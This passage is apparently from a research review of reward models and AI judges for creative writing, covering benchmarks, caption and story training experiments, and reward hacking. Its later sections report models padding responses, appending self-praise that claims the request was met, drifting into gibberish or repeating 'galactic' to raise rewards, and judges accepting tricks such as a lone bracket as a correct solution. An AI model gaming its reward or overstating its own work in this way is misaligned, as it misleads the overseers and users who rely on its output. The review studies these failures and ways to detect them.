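The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts must account for much of the difference. The standard deviation was 1,802 words for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones. The researchers interpret the wider spread among preferred texts as a sign that mediocre writing follows a formula while good writing varies in length. It could equally mean that the matching failed for many pairs.

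If longer texts usually won, a reward model with the common bias towards length should have scored well above 50%. Most did not, which suggests that length decided only some of the pairs. Scoring a rule that always picks the longer text would show how often the longer text won. The answer also affects *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs and repeats the description of them as length-matched.

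### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from the votes of Reddit users who didn't know their votes would be used this way. On the forum r/WritingPrompts, members post story ideas, others write stories in response, and readers vote for those they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as preferred.

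Raw vote counts are misleading, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the more recent story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often at each size of length difference.

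This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years. The test pairs provide somewhat less evidence than 2,480 independent pairs would, since many stories appear in more than one pair. *EnGRICH* (2026), which reuses the test, notes that the test also contains repeated comparisons.

To test whether the filtering helped, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on less filtered versions of the data. One, trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting dates, levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the date rule but weren't balanced for length, reached 70% and nearly always scored the longer story higher. The smaller, cleaner dataset gave better results than either.

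The best AI judge without special training was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini 70%, and small open models between 58% and 66%. A standard reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the 43,827 pairs reached 78%. A Llama model of the same size scored 58% as a judge without special training.

### Does reasoning help?

Fein and colleagues trained a language model to answer with just the letter A or B, and it also reached 78% accuracy. When they trained one to explain its choice first, accuracy fell to 72%. The drop contradicts the idea that judges of creative work need to reason, and they suggest that the explanations add noise.

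How a model learns to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a judge generates its own reasoning and is rewarded for correct verdicts. Imitation raised accuracy on creative-writing pairs less than reinforcement learning did. Judges trained to reason did better on fixed texts than judges trained to answer directly, but they did worse when they supplied the feedback for training a writing model.

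*UniCreative* (2026) reports a score of 80.7% for a generative reward model that works out criteria for each prompt before comparing the two texts. On the same test, it reports 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best standard reward models, which match the LitBench figures. If the test is LitBench, reasoning can at least match direct answers there, though the lead of under three points is modest.

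### Why the two tests give different answers

AI judges appear close to useless on creative writing in WritingPreferenceBench, but the best ones do respectably on LitBench. The choice of judges explains little of this gap, because the same models also scored lower on WritingPreferenceBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%.

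The labels are one likely cause. A vote count combines many readers' reactions, so individual quirks partly cancel out, whereas the scores in WritingPreferenceBench came from three people at a time. Votes also respond to things other than quality, such as a popular author or a story's early lead, and some of these may be easier to predict than literary merit. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives influence voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

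The judges' instructions differed too. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six were instructions to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. A judge could do this well by using information about what Reddit readers enjoy, without good taste of its own.

The pairs also differ in content. LitBench compares stories by different amateur writers, who vary widely in skill and imagination. All the texts in WritingPreferenceBench came from language models, and the filter had removed the worst. Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing ones were dry or hard to follow. Grammatical errors weren't typical of the losers, so filtering for errors can't be the whole explanation.

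LitBench's reward models owe their remaining advantage to training on tens of thousands of earlier votes from the same forum as the test data, whereas the standard models in WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other data. The Llama model's 20-point gain shows how much a small model can learn about a particular audience's taste from examples, but it doesn't show that what the model learned applies to other readers.

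To address part of that question, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 paid readers in the US and UK then compared each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance.

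The researchers take this to confirm that the reward model generalises. It seems to have learned something useful, but the result is far below 78%, even though each comparison was between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Individual readers are harder to predict than vote totals, which must explain some of the drop. Stories by the same model may also be so alike that the best and worst differ little in quality. A developer using the reward model to choose among a chatbot's stories should expect something closer to the lower figure.

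### Choosing one story out of four

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *StoryAlign* by having judges pick the best of four stories, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Their test, StoryRMB, contains 1,133 such sets. AI models wrote most of the stories, but about 250 of the prompts also came with a story by a human writer.

GPT-4o did best among existing judges, at 66.3%, which Xia and colleagues call far too low for practical use. But the judge had to choose among four stories, which is harder than choosing between two. If it has the same advantage over each of the three rejected stories, 66.3% is equivalent to about 86% on pairs under the four-way version of the Bradley–Terry model. Some reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, with the lowest at 14.9%. WQRM, which its developers trained specifically to judge writing quality, scored 24.0%.

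The labels may have favored the AI judges. Four AI models first ranked the stories in each set. If their rankings disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. Otherwise, the models' majority ranking became the draft label, and people only checked it. People are more likely to accept a plausible answer they are shown than to reach it on their own, so the labels probably lean towards the AI models' rankings. None of these four models was among the judges tested, but AI judges often agree with one another.

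Existing judges were much less accurate on sets where a human story was the right answer. Xia and colleagues conclude that these judges favour AI writing, which fits Ismayilzada and colleagues' finding that their AI judges preferred AI stories. But the conclusion depends on the human stories having been better. Members of the public in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study also preferred the AI stories, so different readers might have agreed with the judges.

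Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs. The better one, StoryReward-Qwen, scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% for the model they built it on. Only about 6,000 of the training pairs compared two human stories, with the winner chosen by readership figures. In another 30,000, the rejected story was an AI model's rewrite of a human original, sometimes with a deliberately weaker ending. A further 10,000 compared two AI continuations of a human story, only one of them by a model that had seen the real continuation. An AI model chose the winner in most of the rest.

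The researchers checked their assumptions about the rewrites and continuations on only 20 examples each. The human text always wins in 30,000 pairs, so a reward model could do well by learning to recognise AI prose. That skill would also raise its score on the sets with human winners, even if it couldn't tell a good story from a bad one.

A test on stories by a single AI model is more convincing because a reward model can't identify the better story by its author. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. Xia and colleagues then compared the stories that different reward models chose from each set. People ranked StoryReward's choice below a rival reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. This shows that StoryReward was better than its rivals at picking from a set, but the margin is harder to interpret because the comparisons include ties, in which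 both models chose the same story.

### Ranking cartoon captions

Votes in The New Yorker's caption contest provide an even larger record of one audience's taste. Visitors rate captions one at a time on a three-point scale. A "bandit" algorithm uses the ratings so far to choose the next caption each visitor sees, favoring those where another vote would help most in finding the best captions. The final ranking is by average rating. It should be more precise at the top, because weak captions soon stop receiving many votes.

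In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, agreed with these rankings far more often than paid crowd workers did. The workers were a different group from the magazine's voters, so their lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, compared single captions instead. In the easier version of their task, one caption ranked in the top ten and the other ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. In the harder version, one ranked between 30 and 39 and the other between 300 and 309. The researchers used 279 contests for training and 100 for testing.

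The researchers suspected that a model might fail because it misunderstood the drawing, missed the joke or had different taste from the voters, and they tried to fix each problem in turn. The models read a description of the cartoon instead of looking at it. The researchers checked 379 descriptions by GPT-4o and found mistakes in 89. One described a turtle facing a snake, but the cartoon showed two snakes, one swallowing an animal. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%.

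Next, they added explanations of why each caption might be funny. GPT-4o's explanations lowered accuracy to 71%, while those by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised it to 76%. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. A model can evidently explain a joke well without being able to predict how many people will laugh at it, especially as the prompt asked why every caption was funny, including the bad ones.

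To bring GPT-4o closer to the voters' taste, the researchers told it to answer as each of nine personas, including a literature student, a computer science PhD and Mankoff. It scored 73.5% with no persona and 76.5% as a female lawyer, the best of the nine. Answering as Mankoff did not change the score. These scores come from 200 pairs and have a standard error of about three points, so the best of nine personas could easily come out three points ahead by luck. With the best persona, worked examples and o1-preview's explanations, GPT-4o scored only 67.3% on the full test.

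Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, half easy and half hard, to pick the one that voters had ranked higher.

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five human experts | 78.0% | 61.6% |
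| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert (Mankoff) | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The explanations added about three points after fine-tuning, and the examples of voters' choices accounted for most of the remaining gain. As with the Reddit stories, the model needed evidence of what a particular audience liked. A few thousand pairs provided much of that evidence, but a description of a typical reader provided almost none.

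Zhou and colleagues describe the result as expert-level. In one part of their paper they report that the model did better than the best expert, but it did slightly worse, as they correctly report elsewhere. The model was also close to the average expert. The experts judged only 50 contests, with one pair at each level, and the model's 4.4-point lead on the easier pairs is about one and a half standard errors.

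The experts and the model also had different tasks. The experts saw the drawing and chose the caption they found funnier, and the researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the voters' ranking. The model had learned to predict the voters' choices by training on thousands of them. The experts had no such training, and nobody asked them to guess what voters would like. The experts' score therefore mainly measures how closely their taste matches the public's.

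The model's score therefore shows that it can predict an audience's preferences about as well as experts' taste does, which would be enough for a magazine that wants to shortlist popular captions. It doesn't show that the model has an expert's judgement. Testing that would require training the model on the experts' choices and checking its predictions on captions where the experts and the voters disagree.

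The harder pairs are a better guide to everyday use, because people rarely have to choose between a top-ten caption and one ranked a thousand places lower. On these pairs, the fine-tuned model was right less than two-thirds of the time, and even Mankoff reached only 68%. The voters' average ratings for these captions are close together, so part of the ranking may be chance.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

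Creative tasks have no right answer, but a few comparisons come close to having one. For example, most readers would presumably rate a coherent sentence above a string of impressive words that makes no sense. If a judge rates the nonsense higher, that error is hard to excuse as a difference in taste.

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models rate literary quality, the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and had the models rate each one out of ten. He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at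 the time.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One highly rated example included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and found that it could raise or lower the models' evaluations of them. He warns that models increasingly judge other models' output during development, which could pass the bias on to later versions.

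The ratings stayed high even after the text had lost its meaning, which is more worrying than a preference for ornament over plain prose. That preference alone would be understandable, because the original three sentences have little literary merit. Training on preferences could have caused the high ratings if labellers or AI judges had rewarded vivid vocabulary, but the experiment tested finished models, so it can't show where the tendency began. AFP's account gives the direction of the effect but no scores, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

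Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, agreed that AI judgement can be "short circuited" in this way and that people could exploit it, for example at academic journals that use language models to review submissions. But he doubted that humans are very different. Psychologists have long asked people to rate how profound they find meaningless sentences, and *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) gave language models the same kind of questionnaire. One of its examples is "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity." Asking people to rate Heilig's sentences would show whether the models rate them more highly than people do.

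Other evidence suggests that training can make a judge worse at understanding the question. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed OLMo-2, an open family of models, through its stages of training. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both of the original, untuned models passed. On scrambled text, some trained judges kept choosing the same answer slot regardless of its contents. Training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges.

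Nonsense tests soon become unreliable once their examples are public. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and The Star reports that he later noticed GPT models calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and adjusted the model to recognise the phrases. If so, more accurate ratings of those phrases would not be evidence of better judgement, and a fair retest would need nonsense that the model had never seen.

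## Training experiments with creative rewards

A reward model that ranks existing captions well can still make a language model's captions worse when used in training. The language model changes its writing in response to the reward model's scores, and it can drift towards texts unlike any the reward model learned from. To find out whether its captions get worse, researchers have to train a language model and then have its writing judged by people, or at least by something other than the reward model.

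### The 2024 caption experiment

Zhang and colleagues used votes from The New Yorker's caption contest to compare several alignment methods on one creative task. They started with Mistral 7B, which read a description of each cartoon and wrote ten captions. They held out 91 cartoons for testing and trained on the other contests.

Supervised tuning trained the model to imitate captions from each contest's top 1,000. RLHF and DPO used 1,000 pairs of captions per contest, and the two captions in each pair had clearly different ratings. For best-of-N, the untuned model wrote 50 captions and the reward model from the RLHF run picked ten.

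AI judges then compared each model's ten captions with ten human ones. GPT-4o looked at the cartoon, picked the funniest caption from each set and chose between the two. GPT-4 Turbo read a description of it instead and compared the sets as a whole. The table also shows how much the captions for the same cartoon varied in meaning. Human captions score about 0.75 on this measure.

| Method | Best caption beats best of human top ten | Best caption beats best of median human set | Whole set beats median human set | Variety in meaning |
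|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.65% | 12.64% | 25.82% | 0.535 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.55% | 8.24% | 14.29% | 0.581 |
| Best-of-N | 1.65% | 10.44% | 35.71% | 0.487 |
| RLHF | 2.20% | 13.19% | 24.73% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 10.44% | 30.22% | 31.32% | 0.708 |

DPO did best against the top ten, but the experiment can't rank the other four methods because very few cartoons separate them. All the win rates are multiples of 1/182, which suggests that the judge compared the captions for each cartoon twice, probably once in each order. If so, DPO won 19 of the 182 comparisons, RLHF four, the untuned model and best-of-N three each, and supervised tuning one. DPO's lead over the untuned model is about two and a half standard errors even if each cartoon counts only once.

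Supervised tuning probably did badly because most captions in a contest's top 1,000 aren't very funny. Best-of-N improved the set of captions as a whole but not the best caption in it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model picked out good captions but no outstanding ones. One of its picks for the cartoon of aliens in a mall was a riddle beginning "What do you call it when aliens invade your favorite mall?", which isn't in the form of a caption.

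Part of DPO's success may come from the variety of its captions. The funniest of ten very different captions is more likely to be exceptional than the funniest of ten similar ones. DPO beat RLHF by 17 percentage points when the judge compared best captions with those of the median set, but by only about 7 when it compared whole sets.

None of the tuned models came close to matching good human captions. In a separate check, GPT-4o still preferred human captions ranked around 1,000th to the top ten in 29.5% of comparisons. DPO's captions won 10.44%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model with no training on the contest, won 23.6%, and GPT-4o won 47.8%, though it was judging its own captions.

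### Higher rewards, worse captions

The reward model ranked 74% of held-out caption pairs correctly and could pick better captions from a batch in best-of-N sampling. Training against it for more than a few steps was less successful.

| Training step | Average reward | Whole set beats median human set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 17.0% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 24.7% |
| 20 | 0.019 | 16.5% |
| 30 | 0.131 | 9.9% |
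| 40 | 0.136 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 0.259 | 5.0% |

The captions improved for ten steps and then got steadily worse, even as the reward rose to about ten times its value at step 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model works on ordinary captions, such as those the untuned model writes, but gives misleading scores once training produces different kinds of captions. Humour makes this worse because a small change of wording can ruin a joke. In their view, DPO avoids the problem because it learns only from existing human captions, without scoring new ones.

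This account leaves out another advantage of DPO. Its preferred examples were jokes written by people, so it could learn kinds of joke that Mistral rarely wrote. RLHF can only reinforce captions the model already produces, so it has little to reinforce if few of them are funny. The two methods also started from different models, and DPO's had already learned the format through supervised tuning.

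The comparison with the untuned model understates how much RLHF helped. The untuned model used a long prompt full of advice on writing captions, while RLHF needed a simpler prompt that lowered its starting win rate to 17.0%. From there, RLHF raised the win rate by almost eight points before it began to decline.

The RLHF figure in the first table comes from step 10, its best point. The researchers chose the best version of each model using the same AI judges that supplied the final scores. They divided the contests into only a training set and the 91 test cartoons, so they probably used the test cartoons to choose. That would make every tuned model look somewhat better than it was.

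### Variety, and a check with people

Training increased variety, although an earlier study had found that RLHF reduces it on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DPO produced varied captions because its training data contained many different human captions for each cartoon. Supervised tuning on human captions also increased variety, while best-of-N, which only filtered Mistral's own captions, reduced it. RLHF fits this explanation less well, because it raised variety to 0.599 without directly imitating the human captions.

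People judged only one model, Claude 3 Opus, which had no special training on the contest. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Claude's captions to the human top ten 54.4% of the time, while the crowd workers preferred them 35.4% of the time and Mankoff 1.6%.

The AI judge and the crowd disagreed even more about how Claude's captions compared with weaker human ones. When crowd workers compared the top ten with human captions ranked around 1,000th, they chose the lower-ranked set about 42% of the time, more often than they chose Claude's captions. GPT-4 Turbo, the AI judge, chose the lower-ranked set only 22.5% of the time. Against the top ten, Claude's captions therefore did much better than the thousandth-place ones with the AI judge, but slightly worse with the crowd.

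No people evaluated the captions from the tuned Mistral models, so DPO's win and RLHF's fall from 24.7% to 5.0% both rest entirely on an AI judge's ratings. The fall is probably too large to be explained by a quirk in the judge's bias.

### Jokes chosen by an AI judge

Later humour training did not repeat DPO's success. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on jokes written by two larger models. The larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, four in the voice of each of six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs and ranked them. Ajayi and Mitra trained the smaller model to imitate the top ten jokes for each prompt, then used DPO to train it further on 6,000 pairs, each matching one of the five best jokes with one of the five worst.

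On 400 new prompts, the supervised model scored 1128 and the DPO model 1124 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. A four-point gap means the two would win about equally often. A second AI judge put DPO slightly ahead. A third method, which weighted each joke by its rank, scored 1071.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. In the caption experiment, supervised tuning trained the model to imitate mostly mediocre jokes, which left plenty for DPO to improve. In *HumorGen*, supervised tuning already trained the model to imitate the highest-ranked jokes, and DPO's pairs came from the same ranking. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the choice of training jokes mattered more than the method.

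They also trained versions that planned each joke before writing it. Most of these ranked lower than the versions without planning, apparently because they tended to explain the joke. In another test, they trained the model on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They attribute the drop to the jokes having been written for live delivery. Another possibility is that the AI judge is biased toward the style of AI-written jokes, which only a test with human readers could rule out.

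The supervised model ranked third out of 15 systems, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Llama both selected the model's training jokes and judged the ranking. The second AI judge produced a similar order, so the ranking is less likely to reflect a preference specific to Llama, but it could still reflect one that AI judges share.

The human check was too small to validate the AI judge. Three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen between the two jokes at random. The AI judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). If each pair had only two possible verdicts, a judge that guessed would do at least that well about one time in eight. The 60 pairs were split across 12 different comparisons, with five pairs for each.

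### Comparing stories instead of scoring them

Several newer methods train language models on stories with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The methods differ mainly in where the scores come from.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a generative reward model that compares two texts. The model writes criteria suited to the request, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. The researchers first trained it to imitate 1,000 examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only cases in which Claude picked the human-preferred text regardless of the order the two were shown in. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with human preferences.

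To turn comparisons into rewards, their algorithm picks one response from each group at random as a temporary standard. Every response that beats it earns +1 and the others get −1. The standard improves as the model does. A standard that is unusually good or bad would give nearly every response the same reward, so training skips such groups. It skips a group of 16 when 13 or more results are the same.

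The comparing reward model predicted human choices on fixed texts less accurately than an ordinary one. On pairs of creative and cultural writing, it scored 57.5%, while an ordinary model trained on more data scored 64.7%. But it gave better results in training. On an in-house test of 211 mainly Chinese writing requests, the untuned model scored 1.23, the model trained with ordinary rewards scored 2.83, and Writing-Zero, trained with the comparing model, scored 3.84. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* had found the reverse, that reasoning judges did better on fixed texts and worse in training. Together, the two results suggest that accuracy on fixed texts is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training.

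The experiment changed the reward model and the training algorithm at the same time, so it can't show which change helped. Comparing responses with each other seems unlikely to explain the improvement on its own, because GRPO with ordinary scores also rewards a response only for being better than others in its group.

A separate reward model, trained on human preferences for the same 211 requests, supplied the in-house scores. People directly judged only a related model, Writing-R1, which started from a model already trained to follow instructions. On 166 requests, they preferred Writing-R1 to its starting point 47 times and the starting point 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with ordinary rewards, Writing-R1 had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The human judgments therefore confirm that training helped,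 but not that comparison-based rewards work better than ordinary ones.

### A reward model trained on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger human evidence for this kind of reward. Its model continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations but hadn't explained their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasoning. They kept about 1,400 cases in which Gemini's choice matched the screenwriter's regardless of which continuation came first, and trained a reward model to imitate those examples.

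Reinforcement learning then used the remaining human pairs and extra pairs on which several AI models all agreed. It gave the most weight to the reward model's confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers, and the least to answers the model already reliably got right. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, which seems to conflict with the main text, so it's unclear how much of what the reward model learned came from screenwriters.

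On 500 new pairs judged by screenwriters, the reward model matched their choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size. The standard model's result is surprisingly poor, since another standard model a quarter of its size reached 78% on Reddit stories after training on readers' votes. Screenwriters' choices may be harder to predict, or the standard model may have needed more or different data.

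The researchers then used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a large collection of stories. They used *Writing-Zero*'s technique of comparing each response with a random response from its group. People compared the results on 300 new prompts.

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
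| Same model trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These margins are far too large to be due to chance. The win over Gemini is partly due to the extra reading and training on this task, but the first comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In another test that changed only the reward model, people chose the full system's story 62.7% of the time.

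Li and colleagues credit the written reasoning for this improvement. But the standard reward model was barely better than guessing on the screenwriters' pairs, and any reward model that agreed with people more often might have worked better. A fairer test of reasoning would compare equally accurate reward models with and without it. The researchers also acknowledge that their system reflects the taste of the people who labelled its data.

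### Rewards for the parts that can be checked

Creative requests often include rules that a response either follows or breaks, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a score for writing quality with a check on whether a response followed every rule. An ordinary reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scored the quality, and a general language model checked the rules.

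The obvious approach is to average the two scores, but a beautifully written response that breaks a rule may still come out above its group's average, and training will then reinforce it. *RLMR* instead calculates a penalty for each group that pushes every rule-breaking response below the average. If n responses have scores that add up to S, k of them break a rule, and the best of those k scores v, then

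penalty = (nv + nγ − S) / (n − k)

where γ is the distance by which the best rule-breaker must fall short of the new average. Suppose three responses score 9, 8 and 2, and the second breaks a rule. With γ at 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The second response drops from 8 to 4, the group's average becomes 5, and training reinforces only the first response. Groups in which every response breaks a rule are useless for this purpose, so training skips them.

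The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. WritingBench is a public test of writing quality, scored here by Claude 4 Sonnet. The last two columns give percentage scores on two instruction-following tests.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
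| Average of both | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| *RLMR* | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Rewarding quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and rewarding rule-following alone made its writing worse. *RLMR* improved both, although the rules-only model still did better on ComplexBench. *RLMR* also beat the quality-only model at writing, possibly because the rules kept responses from growing too long. The quality-only model's responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average.

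People rated responses to 200 prompts and found *RLMR*'s satisfactory more often than the other models'. In direct comparisons, it won 45.5% of the time against the quality-only model and 33.5% against the averaged-reward model. Ties were possible, so the size of its lead depends on how often it lost. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75% in expert comparisons, which matches neither figure. The human evaluations are stronger evidence that *RLMR* improves on rewarding quality alone than that its penalty improves on simple averaging.

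One of the paper's examples shows why following the rules isn't enough. A doctor wanted a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with fixed opening and closing sentences. The quality-only model wrote a warm letter but left out the opening sentence, and scored 3. The model trained on averaged rewards included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and scored 2.

### Padding and self-praise

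The caption experiment showed that a reward can rise while the writing gets worse, but it didn't show how the model raised the reward. Jia and colleagues measured two common tricks: making the response longer, and adding an explanation of how well the response meets the request, even if it doesn't.

| Model | Average length | Length of self-explanation | Share of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ordinary rewards | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
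| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised tuning only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The model trained with ordinary rewards spent more than a fifth of its output explaining its own work. Even without those explanations, its responses were about 18% longer than Writing-Zero's. A reward model could easily have learned to reward both habits from its data, because people often prefer detailed answers, and a confident explanation can point out strengths a reader would otherwise miss.

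In one example, a user wanted to text a heartbroken friend, using food as a metaphor and without mentioning the break-up. The version of the Writing-R1 model trained with ordinary rewards wrote the message, then added an analysis praising the message's balance of empathy and respect for boundaries. The version trained with comparisons wrote only the message, but it still added five notes on the thinking behind the card's design when asked for a farewell card for a cat that had been with its owner for 15 years.

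In a more extreme failure, the untuned model's responses began to turn into gibberish early in training with ordinary rewards. The resulting model was largely unreadable and scored only 2.83 on the in-house test, but it scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, the highest of any model in the study and above Writing-Zero's 8.29. This resembles Heilig's finding that GPT models rated literary-sounding nonsense highly.

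### Galactic stories

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, followed reward hacking over a longer training run. They trained Qwen3.5-35B, a recent open model, using a reward model from *LitBench* that had learned from votes on Reddit stories. Over 200 steps, Qwen wrote about 100,000 stories from Reddit prompts.

By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, also rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model scored only the stories, so training must have reinforced this habit indirectly. Thinking about the forum may have helped the model write what the forum's voters liked, and science fiction may have been a reliable way to do so.

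A labeller comparing two stories might reasonably prefer the one about a galactic empire. The repetition becomes apparent only when someone reads many stories written for different prompts. Baldo and colleagues make the same point about a counselling chatbot they trained on psychologists' preferences. Beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but the chatbot came to begin about 60% of its replies that way.

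Their remedy, Dynalize, looks for such patterns during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward scores and labels showing which ones training is about to reinforce. The language model looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage, and it can propose one new penalty if the habit appears in stories for at least two prompts. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty covers it.

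A smaller AI judge then checks every new story against the whole list, and the training reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty comes off the list once none of the sampled stories shows the habit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a deduction of 0.5 lowers the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 38%. A habit can therefore survive if the reward model scores it highly enough to offset the penalty. In the counselling experiment, the most common habits became rarer but didn't disappear.

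The researchers tested the stories on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public benchmark that uses an AI judge.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Average reward near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The run trained on the reward model alone fell about four points after its peak, while the run with penalties peaked higher and fell less than two. But the reward model gave the stories from the run without penalties an average reward 1.26 higher. Taken at face value, that gap implies that readers would choose those stories 78% of the time.

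No human readers compared the stories, so the only evidence that the penalties improved them is an AI judge's assessment. AI models also found the habits and enforced the penalties, so they could have steered the stories towards preferences they share with the benchmark's judge. A simple word count is enough to detect the collapse, so counting can catch some reward hacking in creative work even when nobody agrees on what makes a story good.

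An alternative is to correct the reward model, which Baldo and colleagues tried for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply avoided the known bad habits and the worse one showed at least one of them. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6% versus 78.5%). When they trained a chatbot against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the chatbot exploited the reward model through mostly different habits. They didn't repeat this test with stories, but there is little reason to expect a reward model for stories to have fewer flaws.

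### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

Evolving penalties can deal with a habit only after it appears. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict the first exploit before training began. They used mathematics problems, where an answer key shows when a judge has accepted a wrong answer. Some AI judges mark a single bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

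Their prediction depends on how often the untrained model produces a trick and how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per training step gives the trick's exposure, which is the number of times per step that training will reward it at first. If a model writes 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first trick should become common sooner, although the judge rejects it more often.

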